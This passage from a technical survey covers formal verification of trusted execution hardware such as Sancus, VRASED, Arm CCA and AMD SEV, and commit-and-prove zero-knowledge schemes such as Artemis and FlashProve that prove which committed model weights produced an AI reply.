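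The Sancus proof was handwritten and concerned a handwritten model, whereas VRASED's verification was much more closely linked to its circuit. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes how VRASED's designers checked it. A program in read-only memory computes a keyed hash of the device's memory, while a hardware monitor watches seven signals in the processor and resets the device if something breaks the rules. An automatic model checker examined the monitor's rules in every reachable state, and a theorem prover combined the results for hardware and software. Bognar and colleagues still broke properties that this process had established, since model checking does not cover attacks that use parts of the machine outside the model.

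Bognar and colleagues conclude that formal methods alone can never guarantee the security of a real system. They still value proofs, partly because constructing one can uncover vulnerabilities. They published patches, but warned that these fix only the flaws they had found, not the causes. They also noted that several later designs base their security arguments on VRASED and might have the same weaknesses, although they had not tested this.

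### Learning a model from the hardware

*Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) presents ALVIE, a tool that derives a model of Sancus from the hardware's behavior, because a model written by hand may not match the hardware. The user describes which actions the attacker and the enclave may take. ALVIE then runs many sequences of these actions on a simulator generated from the hardware's source code and records what happens in each cycle. It uses these records to build a finite state machine that predicts the processor's behavior.

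ALVIE builds four such machines, one for each combination of attacker (with or without interrupts) and enclave secret (0 or 1). If the attacker can tell the two secrets apart only with interrupts, the interrupts have introduced a leak. If ALVIE finds no such difference, the result is statistical. With the settings used, there is at least a 96% chance that the learned machines are accurate enough to make the check correct with at least 96% probability. This result covers only the actions the user described.

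The tool rediscovered six of the seven known mismatches and confirmed that their patches worked. It couldn't test the seventh because it didn't support more than one enclave. On the fully patched version, it found two new mismatches, both involving resets. A forbidden memory access or an explicit reset instruction inside an enclave restarted the processor in the implementation, but in the model it returned control to the attacker through an exception, a signal that something has gone wrong.

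Busi, Focardi and Luccio point out that making the hardware raise exceptions, as the model does, would make some enclaves less secure. The attacker could then see the exception even without using interrupts, so two enclaves that had looked the same would look different with or without interrupts. This would satisfy the theorem, because interrupts would no longer give the attacker extra information. Ignoring the forbidden actions where possible would protect these enclaves better, but the hardware would then differ from the model and need a new proof.

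### An error in the theorem

Until 2024, all known problems with Sancus were in the implementation or in what the model left out. That year, *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, showed that a mistake in the model made the theorem false as stated. Several of them had worked on the original proof. They gave two enclaves that are equivalent without interrupts but distinguishable with them, and confirmed the leak on the Sancus implementation.

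The mistake was in the timing of exceptions. In the model, an instruction that tried to access forbidden memory ran for its full length before raising the exception. A long instruction and a sequence of shorter ones could therefore raise an exception at the same moment, even though the forbidden instruction had started at different times. Interrupts could expose this difference in start times.

The proposed correction starts the exception handler as soon as the processor reaches the forbidden instruction. On the hardware, which detects the violation later, a fixed delay of 6 cycles from the start of the instruction has the same effect. An attacker without interrupts can then also distinguish the two enclaves, so they are no longer a counterexample. Busi, Degano and colleagues say their discovery shows the need for machine-checked proofs. A proof assistant would probably have exposed the gap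 in the reasoning, but it couldn't have found the 7-cycle instruction, because the model itself contained the wrong number.

### Arm CCA: verifying the firmware

The Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) isolates virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. An untrusted hypervisor decides how much memory each realm gets, but can't read its contents. The hardware checks every memory access, and firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) handles the hypervisor's requests to create realms, assign memory and run them. A bug in the RMM could give one realm's memory to another, so its code is an obvious target for verification.

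*Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves the firmware correct and secure. The proofs, written in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), cover both the C code and the assembly code. The correctness proof shows that the code refines its specification. The security proof shows that realms keep their confidentiality and integrity even if an attacker controls the hypervisor and all other untrusted software.

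The main technical advance in the Arm CCA proof is its treatment of concurrency. The TAP has a single core, but on an Arm server many cores can run the RMM simultaneously and change the same page tables. The code protects these tables with hand-over-hand locking, in which a core locks the next table before it releases the current one. Arm processors also have relaxed memory, so one core may see another core's writes out of order. The proof accounts for both the concurrent updates and the relaxed memory. It assumes, rather than proves, that the processor enforces its memory checks as specified.

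Arm later took an approach that could keep up with a changing product. In *A Verification Methodology for the Arm Confidential Computing Architecture*, Fox, Stockwell and colleagues (2023) started from the RMM's specification, which defines when each command must fail and what must change if it succeeds. They used a proof assistant to check security properties of the specification. They compared a prototype implementation with the specification using a bounded model checker, which examines every execution up to a fixed limit, and tests designed for concurrency.

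This gives weaker assurance about the code than the 2022 proof, since a bug might appear only beyond the limit or in an untested combination of events. But engineers can repeat the checks whenever the specification or code changes, whereas a full proof applies only to the verified version. Arm's team developed its checks alongside the product, and the product teams adopted them.

### AMD SEV: checking the rules of the interface

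AMD's SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. As Asad and colleagues explain, encryption doesn't stop a hypervisor from replaying an old page or mapping two of the machine's addresses to the same page, since neither requires decrypting anything. SEV-SNP, the newest of the three versions modeled here, therefore adds a reverse map table, which records the owner of every physical page. The processor checks this table when software accesses memory.

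In *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), Weerasena, Das (who works at AMD) and Mishra modeled these mechanisms in Rosette. This programming language can run a program on symbols instead of specific values and pass the resulting questions to an automatic solver. The model has about 1,360 lines and represents AMD's tables of virtual machines, keys and page owners, and the commands that launch, run, migrate and shut down a virtual machine.

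The definitions of confidentiality and integrity are the TAP's two-trace properties, with a virtual machine in place of the enclave.

Availability is new. The definition has one condition for the host and one for the guest, which is the virtual machine. Let $T_g$ be the set of steps at which the guest runs, $T_h$ the steps at which the hypervisor runs, and $R$ the steps at which the guest is ready to run. Let $s_i$ be the guest's state at step $i$. The two conditions are then:

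$$\text{for every } i \in T_g \text{ there is a later } j \in T_h$$

$$\text{for every } i \in T_h \cap R \text{ there is a later } j \in T_g \text{ with } s_j \neq s_i$$

The first condition is that the hypervisor always regains control eventually, and the second is that a virtual machine that is ready to run eventually makes progress.

Weerasena and colleagues checked 23 properties in about 37 seconds. All 14 confidentiality properties and all 7 integrity properties passed. For example, no virtual machine can decrypt memory with another's key, registers are encrypted whenever the hypervisor takes over, and page versions never go backwards, which prevents rollback. The availability property for the host also passed, but the one for the guest failed. This was expected, because a hypervisor that controls scheduling can refuse to run a virtual machine, and AMD doesn't promise guest availability.

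These results are weaker than the definitions suggest. The 21 confidentiality and integrity properties are separate rules about keys, pages and launch steps. Weerasena and colleagues argue informally that the rules cover everything relevant, but they don't prove that the rules together imply the two-trace definitions. Subramanyan and colleagues did prove such an implication for secure remote execution on the TAP. Some checks are also narrow. The published check of page ownership assigns a page to guest number 42 and then tests whether any other guest owns it. This covers every possible other guest, but only after a single assignment, not after every sequence of commands a hypervisor might send. The published code for the host's availability condition has its test reversed and reports a pass if no acceptable trace exists, though this may just be an error in the printed version.

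The model follows AMD's public specifications, and the team refined it with test cases. Nobody has proved that AMD's firmware or circuits match it. The team also left out caches and other internal details of the processor, and assumed that the cloud provider has set up the machine and its keys correctly. The model would therefore miss the kinds of flaw that let researchers forge reports from first-generation SEV-SNP chips. Reviews of real products can find such flaws. Weerasena and colleagues cite Google's security review of Intel's TDX, which identified 81 possible routes of attack and confirmed 10 flaws.

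### Attestation protocols

All these proofs concern isolation. A remote client also depends on the messages that carry an attestation from the chip to the verifier, and researchers usually analyze these with a symbolic model. The model assumes perfect cryptography, so an attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key. But the attacker controls the network and can read, block, replay and recombine messages. A tool such as ProVerif then searches for any combination of these actions that reveals a secret or makes the verifier accept a false report.

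Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer (2021) applied this method to Intel's design in *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification*. Writing the model exposed discrepancies in Intel's documents that could have led engineers to build the system incorrectly. After resolving them, the team proved automatically that the protocol keeps its secret confidential and that the verifier accepts only authentic reports. The proofs apply to the corrected description, so a chip built from a different reading of the documents might not have these properties.

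A later study by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2024), *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-Defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA and Intel TDX*, also modeled two steps that precede the attestation exchange: the manufacturer's provisioning of keys and the machine's startup. When the TDX model included startup, integrity, freshness and secrecy failed if one trusted only the components that Intel had listed as trusted. Freshness means that the verifier can't mistake an old report for a new one. The earlier analysis couldn't have found this problem, because it began after startup and assumed that startup had worked correctly.

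Even a correct protocol shows only which program is running, and the client still has to know what that program does. Cerisier, by Rousseau and colleagues, is a program logic, a set of rules for proving statements about code, that connects a program's identity to its behavior. In its example, a client checks an enclave's answer of 42. The same argument works for any enclave once the user has registered its identity with a statement about what it will attest and proved that its code obeys the statement.

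Rousseau and colleagues also applied the logic to two enclaves that attest to each other and to a trusted sensor. All of their proofs are machine-checked. Before a program becomes an enclave, the machine scans memory to check that nothing else holds a capability for the enclave's memory. The guarantee depends partly on this scan, but Intel and AMD servers have no capabilities of this kind, so the results don't transfer to them directly.

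### Confidential GPUs

Large AI models run mainly on GPUs, and Nvidia has offered a confidential-computing mode since its H100. In a typical setup, an enclave on the CPU receives the client's prompt and sends it over an encrypted connection to the GPU, which holds the weights and does most of the computation. The processor proofs above do not cover the isolation of such a GPU, and no other published proof appears to.

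Asad and colleagues place devices attached over PCIe, the standard connection for GPUs, outside the trust boundary of AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD has an extension for trusted devices, SEV-TIO, but Weerasena and colleagues exclude it from their model. A proof about the CPU can therefore show at most that the enclave sent the GPU the right data and signed exactly what came back. If the GPU used different weights or skipped a layer, the enclave could sign a wrong answer and still satisfy every property proved about it.

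Researchers have verified one part of the connection, the SPDM protocol. Devices including Nvidia's GPUs use this industry standard to authenticate themselves and agree on encryption keys. Cremers, Dax and Naska analyzed version 1.2 in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* and found an attack that completely broke authentication in one of its modes. They proved a corrected version secure in a symbolic model, and their fix became part of the standard. The proof covers the messages between the two devices, but not the GPU's firmware or memory protection.

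A proof of consistent model use on such a system would have to show that the GPU isolates its memory, that its firmware loads the weights the enclave sends, and that the GPU computes $f_W(x)$ correctly. It would also have to connect the two attestations, so that the client knows the attested GPU is the one working for the attested enclave. Outsiders would find it hard to model the GPU accurately because much of the necessary design information is proprietary. Until such a proof exists, a client who relies on a confidential GPU has to trust the manufacturer's design and testing of the GPU, which does nearly all the computation.

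## Proving statements about committed weights: from LegoSNARK to Artemis

A client who doesn't want to rely on a chip manufacturer can ask for a commit-and-prove scheme instead. The method is much older than verifiable inference. *Proposal*, a draft standard for commit-and-prove systems by Benarroch, Campanelli and colleagues, traces it to a 1989 work by Joe Kilian and a 2002 paper on secure computation.

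### Commit once, prove many times

The 2002 paper, *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, by Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, defines commit-and-prove as an ideal functionality. It has a fixed relation $R$ and keeps a list $\bar{w}$ of secret values, which is empty at first. It responds to two kinds of message from the committer:

1. *commit*$(w)$: It adds $w$ to the list and tells the receiver only that a value has arrived.
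2. *prove*$(s)$: It checks whether $R(s, \bar{w}) = 1$. If so, it sends the statement $s$ to the receiver, who can then rely on it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The committer can't change or remove a value on the list, and the receiver never sees the values. Suppose a provider commits to its weights $W$, and $R$ accepts a prompt and answer $(x, y)$ only if $f_W(x) = y$. The client then receives a confirmed pair only if the committed model gives that answer, so all confirmed answers match the same model and the weights stay secret.

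Canetti and colleagues used the functionality to take protocols that are secure only if everyone follows the instructions and make them secure against cheaters. Each party commits to its input and random bits. With every later message, it proves that the message follows the protocol, given the committed data and the messages so far. A provider that proves it computed its replies correctly does the same thing, except that the instructions are a neural network.

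Their simplest way to replace the trusted party uses an ordinary commitment. The committer publishes $c = \mathrm{Com}(w; r)$ and proves in zero knowledge that it knows $w$ and $r$. For each statement $s$, it then proves in zero knowledge that the committed value and $s$ together satisfy $R$. This works for any relation. A general zero-knowledge proof can be as long as the computation it covers, which is too long for a large network, but a SNARK keeps the proof short.

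### The relation that a SNARK has to prove

Matteo Campanelli, Dario Fiore and Anaïs Querol gave the SNARK version its usual form in 2019, in a system called LegoSNARK. The same three researchers co-wrote the draft standard, which bases its definition on theirs. Let $\omega$ be the record of all intermediate values in a run of the model. An ordinary proof of inference uses a relation $R$ that holds if $\omega$ is a correct run of $W$ on $x$ ending in $y$. The commit-and-prove relation adds a condition:

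$$R^{\mathrm{Com}}\big((x, y, c),\,(W, r, \omega)\big) = 1 \iff c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r) \;\wedge\; R\big((x, y),\,(W, \omega)\big) = 1.$$

The client sees $x$, $y$ and $c$, while $W$, $r$ and $\omega$ stay secret. The same $W$ must satisfy both conditions. The full definition allows several commitments, each to a different part of the secret data. A provider could therefore commit to its weights when it releases a model, and commit separately to the hidden prompt each time it edits it.

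A proof for $R$ alone says very little. It says that the provider knows some weights that turn $x$ into $y$, and such weights are easy to find. Take a model with four weights that computes

$$f_W(x) = w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3.$$

If $x = (1, 2, 0, 1)$ and the provider wants to answer 50, it can set $w_0 = 50$ and the other weights to 0, then give a valid proof that this model outputs 50. With a language model, it could adjust the last layer until the network produced the text it wanted. In *Artemis*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) conclude that a proof of inference with hidden weights is not generally useful unless tied to a specific model.

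In LegoSNARK's definition, the commitment doesn't depend on what the provider will later prove. A provider can publish $c$ today and use it next year to prove the model's score on a new benchmark, possibly with a proof system that doesn't exist yet. All proofs that use $c$ then concern the same weights. Benarroch and colleagues count this independence among the main advantages of the approach, along with the freedom to use different proof systems for different statements about the same data.

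The SNARK version is weaker than the 2002 functionality in some ways. The functionality receives $W$ at the start, whereas under the SNARK definition a server can publish a value $c$ that it doesn't know how to open. This is harmless because the server then can't produce any valid proofs. More importantly, the SNARK definition only requires that for every efficient cheater there is some extractor for $W$, which may depend on the cheater's code. A UC proof needs a simulator that works without access to that code, so a scheme that meets the LegoSNARK definition is not automatically secure when run alongside other protocols.

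Some applications don't need to keep the weights secret. If a provider says it serves a published open-weight model, for example, the commitment only has to be binding. Lycklama and colleagues note that EZKL, an open-source tool for proving inference, gets such a commitment with almost no overhead by leaving out the random blinding values. The overhead is large when the weights have to stay secret.

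### Hashing the weights inside the proof

The simplest way to prove $R^{\mathrm{Com}}$ is to treat the commitment check as part of the computation. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) did this for MobileNet v2, an image classifier. The paper presented the first SNARK for a network that classifies full-resolution images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The version of the network it proved had 79% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79% of images, and a client could verify a proof in 10 seconds.

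They used a general-purpose proof system called Halo2, which represents a computation as a grid of numbers from a large finite field. The prover fills in the grid, which must satisfy three kinds of rule. A *gate* is an equation that the cells in a row must satisfy, such as $a \cdot b - c = 0$ for a multiplication. A *copy constraint* forces two cells to be equal. A *lookup* requires some cells to match an entry in a table, which efficiently handles functions like ReLU that are awkward to write as equations. The weights are 8-bit integers, so any commitment fixes this integer version of the network and not the floating-point original.

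To hide the weights, Kang and colleagues added rows that compute a hash of them, and made the hash public. A client can check that the same weights produced two replies by comparing their hashes. Providers can hide the input in the same way. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) also uses a hash of the parameters as its example of a public commitment.

Every weight has to pass through the hash function inside the grid, which adds a lot of work. Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 shuffle individual bits, and reproducing this takes many field operations. A commitment like Pedersen's needs elliptic-curve arithmetic, usually in a different field that the grid has to emulate. Kang and colleagues therefore used Poseidon, a hash function designed for SNARKs. But even Poseidon, in a common configuration, needs about 240 multiplications to process two field elements.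 That is about 120 per weight if each weight takes up one element, whereas a fully connected layer multiplies each weight by an input only once.

At first, the time spent checking the commitment hardly mattered, because proving the inference was so slow. As researchers sped up the inference proof, the check came to take up most of the prover's time. Lycklama and colleagues found that it could take more than 90%. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.2 million weights, existing methods made the whole proof take 11.5 times as long as a proof without the check, so the check accounted for $10.5/11.5$, or about 91%, of the time.

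### Using the commitments that a proof already contains

Halo2 has to commit to the grid anyway. For each column, the prover finds a polynomial that takes the column's values at a set of fixed points, and sends the verifier a commitment to that polynomial. Some of these columns contain the weights, so the prover can show that the commitments to those columns contain the same weights as the public commitment $c$, instead of computing a commitment to the weights again inside the grid. This is a linking proof, and LegoSNARK introduced the general approach.

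The weights are rarely in the same order in the commitment and the grid. Suppose $c$ commits to the weights $(3, 5, 2, 7)$. The grid might have 3 and 5 next to each other in one column, 2 in a second column and 7 in a third, with other data in between. The layout software arranges the grid to make the inference proof fast, and forcing it to keep the weights together would slow that proof down.

Lunar (Campanelli et al., 2020) handles each unbroken run of weights separately. The prover makes a new commitment with the run moved to its position in the grid. A *shifting proof* shows that only the position changed, and a linking proof shows that the moved values match the grid column. The four weights above would need three shifting proofs and three linking proofs. Lycklama and colleagues counted 20 of each for the MobileNet model in their tests.

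Their first improvement, Apollo, does the rearranging inside the grid. It adds a column that contains 3, 5, 2 and 7 in the order used by $c$, with copy constraints that tie each entry to its original cell. Because the new column lines up with $c$, the shifting proofs are no longer needed and one linking proof is enough. For MobileNet, this reduces the number of extra proofs from 40 to one. If the weights don't fit in one column, the provider splits the public commitment into column-sized pieces and links each separately.

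Apollo still uses Lunar's linking proof, which relies on pairings, an operation on some elliptic curves that lets a verifier check a product of committed values without seeing them. Apollo therefore uses a pairing-based polynomial commitment called KZG, which needs a trusted setup. Someone picks a secret number $s$ and publishes values derived from it. In its simplest form, the commitment to a polynomial $p$ is $g^{p(s)}$. Anyone who knows $s$ can find another polynomial with the same value at $s$, and so a second set of weights that fits the same commitment $c$. A provider who knows $s$ could therefore switch models and every proof would still pass. Setup ceremonies reduce this risk by combining secrets from many participants. The setup is then safe if at least one participant deletes their share, but clients have to trust that this happened.

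### Comparing two polynomials at a random point

Artemis, the main construction, removes the pairings. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the four weights above,

$$w(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X^2 + 7X^3.$$

Let all arithmetic be modulo 97, so that the field has 97 elements. The provider has committed to these weights, and on the input $(1, 2, 0, 1)$ they give the answer $3 + 10 + 0 + 7 = 20$. But suppose it secretly runs a different model with weights $(9, -6, 8, 6)$, which gives $9 - 12 + 0 + 6 = 3$. The polynomial for this model is

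$$w'(X) = 9 - 6X + 8X^2 + 6X^3.$$

The verifier picks a random point $\beta$. The prover evaluates the polynomial for the weights in the grid at $\beta$ and proves inside the SNARK that it did so correctly. Outside the SNARK, it opens the public commitment $c$ at the same point, which polynomial commitments allow without revealing the rest of the polynomial. If $\beta = 10$, the committed weights give $w(10) = 7253$, which is 75 modulo 97, but the substitute weights give $w'(10) = 6749$, which is 56, so the verifier rejects the proof.

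The provider escapes detection only if $\beta$ happens to be a point where the polynomials agree. Here the difference is

$$w(X) - w'(X) = -6 + 11X - 6X^2 + X^3 = (X-1)(X-2)(X-3),$$

so it escapes if $\beta$ is 1, 2 or 3. No other substitute could do better, because a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this fact to polynomials in several variables. For $n$ weights in a field with $q$ elements, a random point fails to expose a substitution with probability at most

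$$\frac{n-1}{q},$$

which is $3/97$, or about 3%, in the example. Real proof systems use much larger fields. With 81.3 million weights and a field of about $2^{254}$ elements, the probability is around $2^{-227}$. Even a cheater who tried $2^{64}$ different challenges would have almost no chance.

The bound holds only if the prover has fixed the weights in the grid before learning $\beta$. If the provider knew that $\beta$ would be 10, it could run the weights $(13, 4, 2, 7)$, whose polynomial also equals 75 at that point, since $13 + 40 = 3 + 50$. In Artemis, the prover therefore commits to the columns with the weights first, receives $\beta$, and only then fills in the columns that evaluate the polynomial. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, $\beta$ is a hash whose input includes the earlier commitments, so the extra step requires no interaction with the client.

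### How reusing a commitment can reveal the weights

The check as described so far shows the verifier $w(\beta)$. A single value may seem harmless, but the provider uses the same commitment for every reply, and each proof has a new $\beta$. After four proofs with the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, a client would have

$$w(1) = 17,\quad w(2) = 77,\quad w(3) = 31,\quad w(4) = 18 \pmod{97}.$$

Only one polynomial of degree 3 or less passes through these four points, and its coefficients are 3, 5, 2 and 7. In general, $n$ values at different points reveal $n$ weights. Recovering the weights of the largest model that Lycklama and colleagues tested this way would take 81.3 million proofs, which a busy service could produce. Fewer might be enough, because an 8-bit weight contains at most 8 bits of information and each value contains about 254. About 2.6 million values could therefore be enough to determine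 the weights, although computing them might still be hard.

Even one value is enough to confirm a guess about the weights, and a commitment that allows this is no longer hiding. A competitor who suspects that a provider's secret model is a copy of a published one can convert the published weights to integers in the same way and evaluate their polynomial at $\beta$. If the result matches, the models are almost certainly identical.

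Lycklama and colleagues point out that VerITAS, a system for proving how someone edited an image, includes the external polynomial directly in the argument that enforces its copy constraints. Each proof then reveals values of that polynomial, so VerITAS doesn't achieve the zero-knowledge property its designers claimed.

The standard remedy inside a proof system is to add random blinding values. Halo2 puts them in the unused rows of each column, using slightly more than the number of evaluations the proof will reveal. The prover knows how many it needs because it makes new internal commitments for each proof. But the provider makes the public commitment only once, without knowing how many proofs will use it, so no fixed number of blinding values is certain to last. The designer can either limit the number of proofs per commitment, as in FlashProve, a later system for very large models, or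 make the link reveal nothing. *Sable* gives a figure for how much its proofs leak.

### Hiding the evaluation

Artemis hides each value by adding a fresh random number $\mu$, called a mask. It also uses a second random challenge, $\alpha$. With one public commitment, the link works as follows:

1. The prover commits to the grid columns that contain the weights and $\mu$. It also sends a separate commitment $c_\mu$ to the constant polynomial $\mu$.
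2. The verifier picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at random.
3. Inside the SNARK, the prover computes $\rho = \mu + \alpha\, w(\beta)$ from the weights in the grid, and reveals $\rho$.
4. The verifier computes $c_\mu \cdot c^{\alpha}$, which is a commitment to the polynomial $\mu + \alpha\, w(X)$. The prover shows that this polynomial also has the value $\rho$ at $\beta$.

Step 4 requires the commitment scheme to be homomorphic, which means that multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. Pedersen's scheme has this property but a SHA-256 hash doesn't, so a provider that has published only an ordinary hash of its weights file would need a new commitment before it could use Artemis.

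With $\mu = 20$, $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 10$, the honest provider reveals $20 + 4 \cdot 75 = 320$, which is 29 modulo 97. The client doesn't know $\mu$, and every possible $w(10)$ would give 29 for some $\mu$, so the client learns nothing about the weights. The substitute weights would give $20 + 4 \cdot 56 = 244$, which is 50 modulo 97, and the check in step 4 would fail.

The challenge $\alpha$ prevents the provider from cheating with the mask, since the verifier can't see whether $c_\mu$ contains a constant. Without $\alpha$, the provider could put the polynomial $20 + w'(X) - w(X)$ in it. Adding the committed $w(X)$ would then give $20 + w'(X)$, which matches the substitute weights at every point. With $\alpha = 4$, the external polynomial becomes $20 + w'(X) + 3w(X)$. At $\beta = 10$ its value is $20 + 56 + 225 = 301$, or 10 modulo 97, while the grid gives 50. At any point where the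 two models' polynomials differ, only one of the 97 possible values of $\alpha$ would let the provider pass. The provider's total chance of success is therefore less than $3/97 + 1/97$, or about 4%, and is still negligible in a field of realistic size.

The prover must choose a new $\mu$ for every proof. If it used the same one twice, a client could subtract the two results and get $\alpha_1 w(\beta_1) - \alpha_2 w(\beta_2)$, an equation about the weights with no mask. Reusing the secret $k$ in Schnorr's protocol causes a similar failure. As long as the masks are fresh, a provider can use one commitment in any number of proofs. A client can still learn something about the model from the replies themselves, since no proof system hides what the client is supposed to see.

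An anonymous reviewer found an error in an earlier version of the Artemis protocol. The current version has a full security proof. Lycklama and colleagues left out formal proofs for Apollo, which they expect to be straightforward because Apollo reuses Lunar's linking proof.

### Keeping the extra columns small

The grid now has to evaluate a polynomial with one coefficient per weight. The obvious way is to compute the powers of $\beta$, multiply each weight by its power and add up the results. That needs separate cells for the weights, the powers and the running total. Artemis avoids storing the powers by using Horner's method, which starts from the last weight and repeatedly multiplies by $\beta$ and adds the next one:

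$$\rho_j = w_j + \beta\,\rho_{j+1}.$$

For the weights $(3, 5, 2, 7)$ and $\beta = 10$, the successive results are 7, 72, 46 and 75 modulo 97. Each row of the grid holds one weight and one partial result, and a single gate checks each row against the next.

Large models have more weights than a column has rows. Artemis then puts several weights in each row. With two per row, the example becomes

$$w(\beta) = (3 + 5\beta) + \beta^2(2 + 7\beta),$$

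which takes two rows instead of four and still needs only one column for the partial results. On GPT-2, Horner's method cut the total proving time by 22% compared with computing the powers.

If there are several public commitments, such as one for the weights and one for the hidden prompt, Artemis multiplies each committed polynomial by a different power of $\alpha$ and adds the results. It then checks the sum at one point, so the verifier needs only one external opening for all of them. The method works with any SNARK in which the prover can fix some values before it receives a challenge and others afterwards, regardless of how the SNARK commits to its own columns.

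### What the link costs

Lycklama and colleagues tested seven models, from a digit classifier with 8,100 parameters to a distilled version of GPT-2 with 81.3 million. They compared Poseidon hashing, Lunar, Apollo and Artemis with a baseline Halo2 proof of inference that had no commitment check. Nobody had implemented Lunar's linking proofs before, so they wrote their own version and rearranged the grid for it to avoid needing many more shifting proofs.

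Proving with Poseidon hashing took 3.3 to 17.1 times as long as the baseline when the proof system used KZG commitments. Lunar was faster than Poseidon for some models but slower for those that spread relatively few weights over many columns. Apollo and Artemis took 1.01 to 1.15 times as long as the baseline, and Artemis was always the faster of the two. For VGG-16, proving time with the commitment check fell from 11.5 times the baseline to 1.1 times.

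Memory shows a similar difference. The table gives the prover's memory in gigabytes, with KZG commitments:

| Model | Parameters | No check | Artemis | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 8,100 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 9.97 |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 280,900 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 20.7 |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 764,300 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 28.7 |
| MobileNet (images) | 3.5 million | 179 | 184 | 417 |
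| VGG-16 (images) | 15.2 million | 84 | 95 | 633 |
| Small diffusion model | 19.5 million | 585 | 605 | 1,643 |
| Distilled GPT-2 | 81.3 million | 609 | 679 | Did not finish |

Poseidon failed on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, because it needed more than 4,096 gigabytes of memory, the most on any machine available to the team. Artemis removed most of the overhead of the commitment check, but the rest of the proof remained demanding, and proving GPT-2 still took hundreds of gigabytes.

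Artemis also works without a trusted setup. The proof system can replace KZG with a commitment called IPA, whose public parameters involve no secret. Proving times were very similar, with Artemis adding between 3% and 45% to the IPA baseline. But verification is much slower, because the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation. A client needed 14 milliseconds to check a GPT-2 proof with KZG and 6.6 seconds with IPA. Nearly all of that delay comes from IPA itself, since a proof without any commitment check took 6.4 seconds to verify. Clients who don't trust the setup ceremony may accept a wait of a few seconds for an occasional audit, but not for every message in a conversation.

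### Faster proofs since Artemis

Newer systems have surpassed these measurements in speed and model size. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the field's move from small networks and decision trees to commit-and-prove optimization, large-model inference and systems built for language models. The company Lagrange says in its *DeepProve* documentation that its proving library generates proofs up to 1,000 times faster than existing systems. In August 2026, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* listed a result of 150 seconds per token on a single processor core for Llama-3 8B, which has about 100 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in the Artemis tests. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters.

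The comparison between hashing and linking will stay valid longer than the running times, because hashing requires over a hundred multiplications per weight and Artemis requires only a few. But the 1.1 figure for VGG-16 depends on how slow the rest of the proof was. If the inference part became ten times faster and the link didn't, the link would double the proving time instead of adding 10%. Much of the recent speedup comes from proof systems based on the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a check at one random point. Lycklama and colleagues say Artemis is fully compatible with such systems, but they measured it only on Halo2.

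## FlashProve: proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model with hidden weights

The largest network in the Artemis tests had 81.3 million parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that has proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model almost 5,000 times as large. Meta publishes Maverick's weights, but FlashProve hides them anyway. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that hiding the weights matters to companies that keep theirs private.

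### What one proof establishes

FlashProve proves statements about an integer version of the network. Let $F_W(x)$ be the scores that this version, with weights $W$, gives to every possible next token after a text $x$. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score. By default, a proof covers a window $x$ of up to 1,024 tokens and one token $y$ that follows it. It shows that the prover knows $W$ and $r$ such that

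$$c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r) \;\wedge\; y = \arg\max_t F_W(x)_t.$$

If the provider adds a hidden prompt before the client's own, that prompt is part of $x$, so the client can't check a proof of this form without seeing the hidden prompt.

The proof takes everything in the window as given. Suppose a client sends a 200-token question and gets a 300-token reply. A proof for the last token shows that the committed model would produce that token after the question and the first 299 tokens of the reply, but a cheaper model could have written those 299 tokens. To certify the whole reply this way, the provider would need 300 proofs, each with a window one token longer than the last.

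FlashProve also has an optional policy that, according to *Sable*, checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion than greedy choice. One proof can cover every token because a transformer computes next-token scores at every position of a text in a single pass. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were complete. *Sable*'s own system closes both gaps.

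### Integers and tables instead of floating-point numbers

The integer version starts from a third-party release of Maverick with 4-bit weights. An integer model stores each number as an integer and a scale, for example 0.37 as 37 with a scale of 1/100. Multiplying matrices then takes only integer additions and multiplications, which a proof can handle directly. FlashProve works in the Goldilocks field, which has $2^{64} - 2^{32} + 1$ elements. A sum of $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit integers is at most about $2^{29}$, so it can't wrap around the field and become a different number.

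Rounding needs an extra check. To divide 1,234 by 100 and round down, the prover supplies the quotient 12 and the remainder 34. The proof must then show that $1{,}234 = 12 \cdot 100 + 34$ and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. Without the range check, a cheating prover could supply 11 and 134 instead.

FlashProve uses table lookups for functions such as exponentials, as Halo2 does for functions like ReLU. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each earlier token gets, takes exponentials of scores and divides them by their sum. A small table for this could list the integer nearest to $255\,e^{-k/4}$ for a score $k$ steps below the maximum, starting with 255, 199, 155, 120 and 94. Three tokens with scores 0, 2 and 4 steps below the maximum would then get 255, 155 and 94, or shares of 50.6%, 30.8% and 18.7%. Exact exponentials would give 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%.

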